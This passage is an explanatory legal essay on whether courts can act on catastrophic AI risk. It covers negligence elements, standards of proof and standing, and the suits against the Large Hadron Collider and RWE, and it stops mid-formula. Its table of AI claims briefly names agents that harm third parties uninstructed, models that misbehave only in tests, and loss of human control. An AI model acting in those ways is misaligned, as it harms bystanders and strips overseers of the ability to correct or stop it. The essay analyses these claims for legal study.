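# Courts and catastrophic AI risk: which claims meet the legal tests of harm, causation and proof

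## What a court asks before it acts on a feared harm

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have argued about it for years, and in the 2020s the argument reached the courts. The cases range from a mother's suit over her son's suicide after he had talked with a chatbot to a November 2026 suit for an injunction against five AI companies. In such cases, a judge decides whether one person has a right to a remedy against another, based on admissible evidence, rather than whether AI is dangerous in general. A warning that persuades scientists may therefore be of little use in court.

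### Payment after harm, orders before it

Most private lawsuits over injury concern harm that has already happened. The plaintiff (the person who sues) asks the court to make the person or company responsible pay damages, which is money to compensate for the loss. Lawyers call this field tort law, and its most general claim is negligence, which means that the defendant's carelessness injured the plaintiff.

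A plaintiff who fears a future injury needs an injunction, a court order to do or stop something. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before any trial. Because this restricts the defendant before anyone has proved a wrong, judges require more than sincere worry. In US federal courts, the plaintiff must have standing, a stake in the form of an actual or imminent injury, and must also show that irreparable harm is likely without the order.

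For ordinary accidents, damages also help prevent harm, because companies take care to avoid having to pay them. This deterrent weakens as the feared harm grows. A company cannot pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

In a criminal prosecution, the state brings the case and asks for punishment. It can sometimes act before anyone is hurt, because legislatures have made some dangerous conduct a crime in itself. Driving drunk, for example, is an offence even on an empty road. But the prosecutor can only charge conduct that an existing offence covers.

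A regulator can impose a rule before anyone has been harmed and without finding anyone at fault. Justice Groban (2026) describes how this works for American medicines in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, a California Supreme Court ruling. A manufacturer may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, after trials that typically begin with 20 to 80 people and end with several hundred to several thousand. No patient has to sue for those trials to happen. The makers of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models beneath today's chatbots and agents, face much lighter rules. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) calls advance regulation of these developers "anemic" and concludes that tort law will govern the field until that changes. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best of the available torts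 but thinks it is inadequate alone, because a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason not to investigate its models' dangers, or not to disclose them.

### The elements of negligence

To win a negligence claim in a US state court, a plaintiff must establish five elements, which *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists as duty of care, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. Three of these involve foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated harm of this general kind, and it has a different role in each.

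One evening in February 2004, for example, a truck driver for the grocery company Ralphs pulled off a Californian freeway to have a snack. He stopped on the dirt about 16 feet from the traffic, where a sign allowed emergency parking only. Adelelmo Cabral, driving home from work at 70 or 80 miles an hour, veered off the road, hit the back of the trailer and died. He had probably fallen asleep or been taken ill. His widow sued Ralphs.

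**Duty** is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, and a judge decides whether it exists. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a driver lost control of his vehicle and hit a Ralphs truck stopped beside a freeway. Ralphs argued that it owed him no duty, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that foreseeability at the duty stage concerns a whole category of conduct, so the question was whether people can generally expect that a vehicle stopped beside a freeway may be hit by one leaving the road. They plainly can, and whether the truck stood six, 16 or 26 feet from the lane did not affect the answer.

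It could affect **breach**, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The jury normally decides breach, and here foreseeability is a matter of degree and detail. The jury would consider how likely a collision was at this spot, how bad it would be, and how easily the driver could have avoided the risk, given that there were two truck stops within about three miles. Abungu explains that courts demand more care as the possible injury becomes more severe, as well as more likely. This matters for AI because a small chance of an enormous harm can call for a lot of care.

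Conduct is a **factual cause** of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, whether or not the harm was foreseeable. Cabral's pickup had a broad stretch of open, hard-packed dirt in front of it, so the jury could find that he would have rolled to a stop if Ralphs's truck had not been there. Ralphs argued that a truck parked there for a real emergency, which the sign allowed, would have killed him just the same. The court replied that the proper comparison is with no truck at all, and that a better excuse for the stop would have changed only whether it was careless. Much depends on how the careless act is described. If the complaint is that an AI developer released a model, the comparison is with a world without that model, but a plaintiff who complains that the developer skipped one safety test must show what the test would have changed, which is much harder.

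**Proximate cause** limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. This is the third use of foreseeability, and here courts compare the injury that occurred with the dangers that made the defendant careless. In the Iowa case *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, Justice Hecht (2009) repeats an illustration from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. A hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Cabral's death, by contrast, was the kind of harm that makes freeway parking dangerous.

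The last element of a negligence claim is **damage**. The jury put 90 percent of the fault on Cabral and 10 percent on Ralphs, which left Cabral's widow with $475,298. Without an injury she would have had no negligence claim, however badly the truck was parked. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink equally and drive home, equally careless, but one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. One could add a third friend, just as careless, who gets home without hitting anything and so owes no damages in tort.

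Much of the legal dispute over new technology is about how broadly to describe the harm that someone should have foreseen. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, a couple left a dismantled trampoline unsecured about 38 feet from a gravel road. A storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved and rolled his car. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the couple could not have foreseen this. Iowa's supreme court revived the suit and removed foreseeability from the duty question, leaving foreseeability to the jury. Arizona and Wisconsin have done the same, but in most states foreseeability is still part of duty, so a judge who finds a harm unforeseeable can end the case before a jury hears it.

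Abungu expects plaintiffs in AI cases to describe the risk broadly, as the chance that an autonomous agent might injure someone, and developers to describe it narrowly, as the exact and surprising chain of steps that the system took. Abungu argues that judges deciding duty should accept the broad description, because developers chose opaque and autonomous designs for performance and should not benefit from the surprises. A developer could offer only a weak defence by answering that the whole industry builds models this way, since courts have often held that a common practice can still be careless. But Abungu's argument shows only that a developer should have expected surprises of some sort. A jury deciding proximate cause will still ask whether the particular injury was among the risks that made the design careless.

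The California Supreme Court tightened the duty test on 3 August 2026, in a ruling relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco. Patients who had taken an HIV drug said that its maker, Gilead, had delayed a safer one to protect its profits. They conceded that the drug they took was not defective. Justice Groban and the majority found no duty. They held that foreseeability must be judged as of the time the company made its decision, without hindsight, and for drug makers as a class. They reasoned that no manufacturer could know from early trials that the new drug was safer, and that the patients' injuries depended on later trials, the FDA's approval and doctors' choices, a "speculative chain of intervening events". Justice Evans, in dissent, would have let the fact finder decide what Gilead knew. The ruling helps an AI developer accused of failing to finish a safer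 system more than one whose released model has already hurt somebody, because in the second case no such chain of events separates the product from the injury.

### How sure a court must be

The U.S. Supreme Court described three standards of proof in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). In an ordinary civil suit over money, the plaintiff must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because society prefers to bear almost all of that risk. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two and is for civil cases with more than money at stake, such as deportation or allegations of fraud. The Court acknowledged that nobody had studied how jurors understand these phrases.

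*Addington* itself concerned a feared harm. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, on the ground that he was probably dangerous. The Court required clear and convincing evidence. It declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, reasoning that this standard suits "specific, knowable facts" and that psychiatrists predicting danger might never be able to meet it. Courts therefore do act on predictions, even to confine a person, but the prediction in this case rested on a record of threats, assaults and property damage that Addington did not dispute.

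A 5 percent probability can have different effects in court depending on whether it concerns a past fact or a future chance. Lord Diplock (1970) gave the classic English statement of this distinction in *Mallett v McMonagle*. A court deciding what happened in the past treats anything more probable than not as certain, but when it assesses what will happen, it estimates the chance and adjusts the damages to match.

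Suppose a woman falls ill, and the evidence gives a 5 percent chance that a factory's chemical was the cause. She gets nothing, though at 51 percent she would have won in full. Now suppose the factory has admitted causing her illness, and she has a 5 percent chance of needing a $200,000 operation later. The court can award her $10,000 for it, because damages for a possible future harm are proportional to its probability, even when that is below 50 percent. A judge quoted in *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) accordingly saw little difference between a future chance of 51 percent and one of 49 percent.

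A 5 percent chance of an AI disaster fits neither calculation neatly. The woman's $10,000 is no precedent, because nobody has yet suffered the injury that an award of damages would require. The plaintiff has to prove that the disaster will probably happen only if the governing rule says so. In principle, the plaintiff could prove, to the ordinary civil standard, that a 5 percent risk exists today. The judge would then decide whether the law treats a risk of that size as enough for the court to act.

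How likely a feared harm must be varies widely from one legal rule to another. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), an asylum seeker's fear of persecution can be "well founded" even if persecution is less likely than not. A ten percent chance is enough, according to *When Does Fear Become "Well-Founded?"* by the former immigration judge Chase (2019). In English child-protection law, the case note *Evidence allowed* records a ruling that "likely" harm to a child means a real possibility that a court cannot sensibly ignore given how serious the harm would be. The majority added that where the parties dispute whether the child has already suffered harm, the court may base its prediction only on proven past harm.

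That condition is hard to meet for warnings about AI. A 5 percent risk estimate for a chemical may come from counting sick people, but a researcher's 5 percent estimate for human extinction is a judgement about something that has never happened. A US federal court would first have to decide whether to hear that judgement under Rule 702, its test for expert opinion.

### Five kinds of AI claim

People who say that AI is dangerous may mean several things, and the legal tests apply differently to each. A basic distinction is between misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend.

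| Claim | What it alleges | Alignment failure or misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| User harm | An AI system injures its own user through advice or manipulation | Usually an alignment failure |
| Malicious use | An AI system helps a person who means to do harm | Misuse |
| Uninstructed agent harm | An AI agent harms a third party though nobody told it to | Alignment failure |
| Test behaviour | A model shows bad tendencies, but only in tests | Evidence of a possible alignment failure |
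| Loss of control | People can no longer stop or correct an AI system, with extinction as the worst outcome | Alignment failure in most versions |

User harm gets only a "usually" because the developer's intentions can be mixed. A company may deliberately train a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot may then keep a suicidal person talking in ways the company did not want. The plaintiff does not have to establish whether that is misalignment or bad design, so long as reasonable care would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves much as a human criminal or deliberate wrongdoer would, the plaintiff should get to a jury without further proof of breach. The proposal applies to uninstructed agent harm as much as to chatbots, and it would spare victims from having to find the fault inside a system that its own makers may not fully understand.

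A claim over malicious use must first establish a duty, and people ordinarily have no duty to control what others do. In an older Californian case discussed in *Cabral*, a woman left her key in the ignition and a thief took the car, but she owed no duty to the person he injured. Courts do make exceptions. In a case about crime on business premises, the California Supreme Court weighed how foreseeable the crime was against the burden of preventing it, and said that less foreseeability may be enough where simple measures would prevent the harm. On that reasoning, a developer that could easily have blocked a request for help with a weapon is more likely to owe a duty than one that would have had to withdraw a generally useful model.

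Claims about test behaviour and loss of control do not meet the last element of negligence, actual harm, because nobody has been injured so far. Test results can still serve as evidence in another case, for instance to show that a developer knew what its model might do before an agent did it, but there is no such case in which to raise loss of control. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it too compensates only for harm that has occurred. Anyone who wants a court to act on a fear of losing control therefore has to ask for an order in advance and support the request with facts that a judge can find today.

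## The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) asked courts in the United States and Europe to stop it before it could do harm. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses the LHC to smash protons together at almost the speed of light in a tunnel under the border between France and Switzerland. The plaintiffs feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth, grow, and eventually consume the planet. Every court refused to stop the machine, partly for reasons unrelated to physics.

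### The case for the collider's safety

Physicists had changed their safety argument more than once by the time of the suits, as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). In 1999 they said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might have enough if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then relied on Hawking radiation, a predicted effect that would make a tiny black hole evaporate at once. Nobody had observed the effect, and in 2004 Bill Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned it.

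CERN therefore wanted an argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate, and it based one on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the atmosphere for billions of years. They have caused about as many collisions as a million LHC experiments would, without destroying the Earth. The argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this gap by considering white dwarfs, dead stars so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers still observe. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

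### Two American dismissals

Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in a US federal court in March 2008. Treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in France and Switzerland, and a Swiss court dismissed another plaintiff's case for that reason. Wagner and Sancho concentrated on the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The plaintiffs argued that the agencies had to prepare one for the LHC.

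In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction because the United States' role in the collider was not a major federal action. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009) explains that the country had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no say in how CERN ran the machine. Gillmor did not need to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, but she remarked that their injury was arguably "conjectural and hypothetical", according to Cuniberti's *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (2008). She also wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that the plaintiffs take it to politicians. If they had won, they would have gained only a pause while the agencies wrote a report.

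The collider had broken down after nine days of operation, and Wagner's appeal was still pending when CERN restarted it in November 2009. In August 2010 three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in a five-paragraph ruling, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). This time the court found that Wagner lacked standing, which requires an injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that the court's order would help.

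Wagner failed all three tests. He had alleged only that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and the judges held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They also found no causal link between the alleged harm, the destruction of the Earth, and the US government's failure to prepare an environmental impact statement, because CERN had built the collider and controlled it. A court order would not have helped, because Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit and an order against the US government would not have bound CERN.

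The last two grounds would have defeated Wagner even if he had proved that the black hole would form. Only the first concerned the danger itself, and the judges gave it a few sentences in a ruling they marked as non-precedential. *Sancho* is therefore weak authority on how a court should treat a serious extinction risk. It better illustrates what happens when a plaintiff sues the wrong defendant.

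### How close a future injury must be

On the injury requirement, the Ninth Circuit judges relied on *Central Delta Water v. United States*, a 2002 opinion by Judge Reinhardt on when people who fear an injury may sue to prevent it. Californian farmers expected the government's management of a reservoir to make their irrigation water too salty for their crops. The court let them sue before the crops died because they faced a "credible threat" of harm. Salt was already known to damage crops, but the black hole Wagner feared existed only in theory.

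The U.S. Supreme Court has since described the requirement more strictly. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to foreign contacts. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a feared injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs was not, because the government would have to target those contacts, choose to use this law, get a judge's approval and successfully intercept calls that included the plaintiffs. The Court also refused to count the money they had already spent on precautions, since otherwise anyone could gain standing by paying to avoid an imagined danger. In a footnote, however, it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" as enough.

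*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) treats the risk of future harm differently in claims for damages and claims for injunctions. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the risk that the agency would later send out their files was not an injury for which they could demand money. The Court added that a person exposed to a future harm may seek an injunction against it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Someone who fears an AI disaster might therefore be able to seek an injunction, but the Court did not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

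It also left unclear whether a worse harm can make up for a lower probability. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about greenhouse gases, the Supreme Court said that a risk of catastrophic harm was real "though remote". But Massachusetts was already losing coastline to the sea, and the Court gave it extra latitude because it was a state. Two years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Court held that a large environmental group could not sue based on the statistical likelihood that one of its members would be harmed. Mank (2010) expected this restrictive approach to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had been generous to plaintiffs who, like Wagner, complained of skipped procedures. Mank prefers a test of whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm. Wagner would probably have failed that test too, but a plaintiff with laboratory evidence of a dangerous AI system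 might pass it.

### The German refusal

German law explicitly requires a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, believed the collider might destroy the planet in less than five years. She asked the courts to make Germany, a CERN member state, press for a limit on the collider's energy until someone had disproved the danger by experiment. Two administrative courts refused, and she complained to the constitutional court that Germany was violating its duty to protect her life.

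The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, accepted much of her legal premise, which gave her a more favourable rule than any Wagner had. It held that the greater the possible harm to life, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. Where a scientific project might have apocalyptic consequences, scientists must have "practically excluded" them. If experts are seriously discussing such a disaster or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take precautions and stop any participation of its own in the project.

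She still lost, because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. The judges held that a person cannot substantiate a warning by demanding that the government refute it, and that general mistrust of the laws of physics is not a reasonable doubt. She had to answer the arguments against her at a competent scientific level, but she relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she said nobody had published or even worked out in outline. The scientists on her side said only that others had not disproved their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. The judges wrote that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from the need to substantiate her warning, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by inventing a warning to fit it.

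The court also left the weighing of scientific opinion to the government and checked only that ministers had done it responsibly. It distinguished this case, in which the existence of any danger was disputed, from its earlier rulings on nuclear power, where the only dispute was whether engineers could contain radioactivity that everyone agreed was deadly. The woman tried again later, and Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules* reports that the higher administrative court in Münster found no objective reason to doubt CERN's safety reports.

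### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

An American plaintiff who gets past standing still has to qualify for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training to protect whales. The plaintiff must show four things:

1. She is likely to win at trial.
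2. She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours her.
4. The order is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit had previously accepted a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court said that this was too lenient.

Extinction is irreparable, but a plaintiff who shows only a one-in-a-million chance of it has not shown that it is likely. The plaintiff therefore fails at the second step, and the judge never reaches the third, where the loss of the planet would outweigh anything on the other side. Read literally, "likely" would also exclude a 5 percent chance.

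A judge could instead multiply the harm by its probability. Judge Learned Hand proposed this for negligence in the 1940s: a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause. Johnson discusses an example from another federal judge, Richard Posner, about an older collider on Long Island that critics also feared. Posner estimated the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, a gain of $400 million. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years and valued the loss at $500 trillion. The expected loss was therefore $500 million, which exceeded the gain, so by this test the collider was not worth running.

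Posner admitted that he had plucked the yearly benefit "out of the air". Johnson raised it from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which gave the same collider a net benefit of $1.1 billion. The value assigned to extinction affects the result far more, as the table shows. The collider is worth running only if the expected loss is below $400 million.

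| Value put on extinction | Basis | Expected loss at 1 in a million | Expected loss at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion | $50,000 a life, doubled for future people, then discounted | $500 million | $500 |
| $30 quadrillion | $5 million for each of 6 billion people | $30 billion | $30,000 |
| $3.87 septillion | $129,000 per person per year for 5 billion years | $3.87 quintillion | $3.87 trillion |
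| Infinite | No sum could make up for it | Infinite | Infinite |

If the possible loss is treated as infinite, the calculation rules out the experiment unless the probability of disaster is exactly zero. Johnson points out that the physicists' phrase "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could mean either zero or one in a trillion, so it does not settle the result. *Winter* avoids this problem only by ignoring how bad an unlikely disaster would be.

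### Johnson's alternative

Johnson wanted judges to hear such cases properly, and he began by arguing that they have the power to do so. Courts can forbid careless conduct before it has hurt anyone, though they rarely do, mostly because police and regulators deal with it first. In a 1946 case, a railway feared that a Kentucky coal mine would bring a mountainside down on its trains. The trial judge thought it improbable that a slide would hit a passing train and refused an injunction. The appeal court reversed, ruling that "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". That statement is broader than the case required, since the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip and doubted only that it would do so as a train passed.

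Next, Johnson applies an older version of the injunction test, under which a plaintiff needs only to raise "serious questions" if the balance of hardship tips sharply in her favour. (The Ninth Circuit kept a form of this test after *Winter*, but plaintiffs there must still show that irreparable harm is likely.) When the alleged harm is the end of the world, the balance always tips that way, so the outcome depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge cannot decide that by checking the physics, especially at a hearing that may take place ten days after the defendant receives notice.

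The judge would normally turn to experts, but Johnson argues that the usual ways of screening them fail here. American judges ask whether an expert's theory can be tested. The only test of the black hole theory was to run the collider, and even years without incident would not strictly prove it safe, because a black hole might grow slowly. Judges also ask whether other scientists generally accept the theory. But the plaintiffs' complaint was that particle physicists as a group had misjudged the risk of their own experiment, so the group's agreement could not settle the matter. The experts on both sides also had a stake in the outcome, because they feared for either their careers or their lives.

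Since cost-benefit analysis fails too, Johnson proposes that judges examine how the people vouching for safety reached their conclusion. He suggests four subjects:

- **The theory.** A new or fast-changing theory deserves less trust. CERN had abandoned two safety arguments within a decade.
- **The work.** Scientists make mistakes in calculation, data and assumptions. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had left a reaction of one lithium isotope out of their model.
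- **The group.** People who have spent their careers on a machine may find it hard to believe that it is dangerous, and colleagues may punish dissent.
- **The interests.** The authors of a safety assessment may gain from a favourable answer.

On the second subject, Johnson borrows a calculation from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University. An expert's estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, so the full probability of disaster, *P(X)*, has two parts:

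*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Here *A* means that the expert's argument is sound. Suppose the expert puts the risk at one in a billion. Scientists retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. If we use that rate as the chance that the argument is wrong, and assume for illustration that the risk would then be one in a thousand, the total risk is about 64 in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, which is a good reason to distrust extremely small estimates. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess that a judge has no obvious way to improve on, and 64 in a billion is still far from "likely".

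Johnson's evidence about conflicts of interest is stronger. All five members of the CERN panel that declared the LHC safe were CERN employees. They relied on Giddings and Mangano, one of whom worked at CERN while the other was about to take up a visiting position there. Johnson remarks that a drug company would cause a scandal if it assessed its own product this way. Three of the four people who wrote the main safety review for the Long Island collider planned to do experiments on it. In their first version, the four put the upper limit on the risk at one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected, they changed the limit to one in 50,000 and no longer claimed to know what risk was acceptable. One of the four, Frank Wilczek, later joined two other physicists in a brief, which Gillmor noted in her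 order that she had considered.

Johnson's evidence about the group is weaker. At a talk in 2008, the CERN physicist John Ellis asked the audience to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome. Ellis may only have been joking, and a judge would need testimony from CERN's staff to know.

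### Could any crank stop any project?

Johnson accepts that if a judge may halt an experiment without understanding the science, a person with a frightening enough story could stop almost anything, and he warns that courts could become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors. But he thinks that turning all such cases away is just as bad, since scientists' judgements about the safety of their own work would then be beyond the reach of law. He argues that the four subjects give a judge something to make findings on other than the size of the feared harm. For example, someone who invents a disaster cannot also invent the employment records of a safety panel. Johnson also rejects the argument that scientists may be wrong now because they have been wrong before, since it would count equally against every experiment.

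This is only a partial answer, because the people who understand a frontier project best are usually the people who built it, so a judge will find conflicts of interest in safe projects as well as dangerous ones. A conflict is a reason to want an independent review, but it is little evidence of whether the disaster can happen. The German court's requirement deals with cranks better, because the plaintiff must explain the danger before anyone has to investigate. Johnson's questions would be more useful after that stage, once a plaintiff has given a coherent account. Johnson took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC, and wrote that the black hole did not keep him awake at night.

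### How AI differs from the collider

CERN could answer its critics by pointing out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI developers have no such natural evidence, so a claim that the next model is safe must rest on tests of the model and its safeguards. People who fear an AI disaster cannot derive it from physical law, and much of their case depends on how future systems will behave.

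The defendants also differ in what they have said about the risk. CERN's safety panel said that the collider presented "no conceivable danger". In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A plaintiff can generally use an opponent's own statements as evidence. This one would make it hard for these companies to dismiss the fear as one held only by cranks, and it would help meet the German requirement that experts take the danger seriously. It also matters to Johnson's inquiry into interests, because a company has a motive to deny that its product could kill everyone, which makes an admission of the risk more credible. Some critics reply that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, which would make the admission weaker evidence.

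An executive who says that a risk exists has not said that it is "certainly impending" or that a particular model creates it. A federal judge applying *Clapper* would want to know the steps between that model and the injury, and how likely each one is. AI companies based in the United States are easier to sue than CERN, but an order against one of them would leave its competitors free to build the same thing, whereas the LHC was one machine and an order against CERN would have removed the danger that Wagner feared. State courts need not follow the federal rules on standing, and California's rules on standing and injunctions apply to the November 2026 suit to halt frontier AI development.

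## A Peruvian farmer's claim against RWE: how probable must a flood be?

In the collider case, Germany's constitutional court accepted that the state must act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but the woman who sued had not identified a coherent danger. A German civil court later considered a danger that engineers could measure. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, wanted the German energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house from a flood that had not happened. In May 2025, after almost ten years of proceedings, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed his claim because the flood was too unlikely (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2025).

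### The lake above Huaraz

Lliuya co-owns a house in the Andean city of Huaraz. Meltwater from a glacier collects in Lake Palcacocha, about 25 kilometres away at an altitude of 4,560 metres. A moraine, a natural wall of rubble left by the glacier, holds the water back. In 1941 the moraine broke, and the flood destroyed much of Huaraz and killed several thousand people. The authorities later built two dams and installed siphons. Even so, the lake grew from about 4 million cubic metres in 2003 to more than 17 million in 2009. The siphons then lowered it, but in 2016 it returned to that level. Lliuya feared that ice or rock would fall into the lake and push a wave over the dams.

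He blamed global warming, and RWE for contributing to it. He claimed that RWE's power stations had produced 0.47 percent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions since 1965, and later corrected this to 0.38 percent. He asked the court to declare that RWE must pay that percentage of any flood protection costs he had to bear. As a fallback, he asked that RWE permanently remove its share of the water, which he put at 81,780 cubic metres. RWE said the siphons could drain more than that in a day.

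A lower court in Essen dismissed the suit in 2016 for lack of factual causation, reasoning that the danger of a flood would exist even without RWE's emissions. Lliuya appealed to the court in Hamm, which decided in 2017 to hear evidence.

### Suing before the flood

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that anyone interfering with their property remove the interference, and seek an injunction if they have reason to fear more. Although the wording covers only further interference, German courts also allow owners to seek an injunction before any has occurred. The owner must show that the harm is concrete, expected within a foreseeable time, and sufficiently probable.

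The person responsible, whom German lawyers call the "disturber", must then do what is necessary to prevent the harm. If the disturber refuses, the owner can have the work done and recover the cost. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the disturber pays regardless of fault. The judges asked whether Lliuya had to tolerate the result, not whether RWE had behaved badly, so RWE's government permits were no defence. To win a negligence claim in the United States, Lliuya would have needed to show both a careless act and an injury.

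Section 1004 protects property, but the judges mentioned that German courts recognise a similar claim for threats to life and health. This matters for people who fear an AI system, because few of them are worried mainly about their property.

### How 0.38 percent can be a cause

Before hearing evidence, a German court checks whether the plaintiff would win if everything he alleged were true. On that assumption, the Hamm judges disagreed with the Essen court about causation. Without RWE's emissions, the glacier would have melted a little less, so the danger would not have existed in exactly this form. The emissions were therefore a necessary condition of the danger in that form, though far from a sufficient one.

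German law also limits liability to causes that are generally capable of producing such a harm and that significantly raise its risk. The judges held that an ideally well-informed observer in RWE's position could have foreseen the harm by the mid-1960s, when the climate scientist Charles Keeling's measurements already showed carbon dioxide building up. To decide whether RWE's 0.38 percent share was significant, they compared it with the shares of other emitters. None had more than 3.6 percent, and RWE ranked 23rd among the 81 largest. They also rejected RWE's warning that everyone would soon be suing everyone, because its power stations emitted about 164 million tonnes in 2013, whereas an average German causes about ten tonnes a year.

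RWE relied on a 1987 ruling against the owner of a dying forest, who could not trace his losses to particular polluters. The Hamm judges replied that where acid rain falls depends on the wind, whereas carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere and has the same effect wherever it comes from. They described the steps from power station to flood as almost linear and physically calculable, with no third party intervening. It made no difference that the power stations and the house were on different continents.

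Sources disagree about how much this reasoning will help later plaintiffs. Germanwatch, the environmental group that backed Lliuya, says in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that the court made legal history by confirming that major emitters can be liable. Pellon Ricciardi, in *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), also sees a step forward for climate litigation but has a reservation about its long-term relevance. RWE (2025) announced that campaigners had failed to create a precedent. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) that the liability reasoning does not bind other courts, because the judges did not need it to dismiss the claim.

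Morgan Lewis is right about the legal status, but the court also never tested how far RWE's emissions had melted the glacier. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the judges did not have to, because the claim already failed on another requirement. They accepted that a plaintiff may prove a contribution by calculation, but nobody has yet had to defend such a calculation against RWE's experts. That could still happen. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a paper from the German parliament, reports that Lliuya's lawyer has spoken of possibly representing one of Lliuya's neighbours.

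### How the experts reached 1 percent

The court appointed two experts: Rolf Katzenbach, a specialist in soil and rock engineering from Darmstadt, and Johannes Hübl, a specialist in alpine hazards from Vienna. In May 2022 they travelled to Huaraz with two of the judges and both parties. They surveyed the area around the lake by drone and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain.

Peruvian agencies had identified blocks of ice that might break off above the lake. The experts then simulated the fall of the largest block, the wave it would raise, the water that would pass over the dams, and the flood's path down the valley. They used two independent programs for the ice falls and checked them against avalanches from 2003, 2019 and 2021.

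To find out how often a wave of a given height would occur, they fitted a Gumbel distribution, a statistical curve for extreme events, to the waves recorded at the lake over about 20 years. They had four events at first and added a fifth from January 2024. The curve gives a return period, the average time between waves of at least that height. If the return period is *T* years, the chance of at least one such wave in *n* years is:

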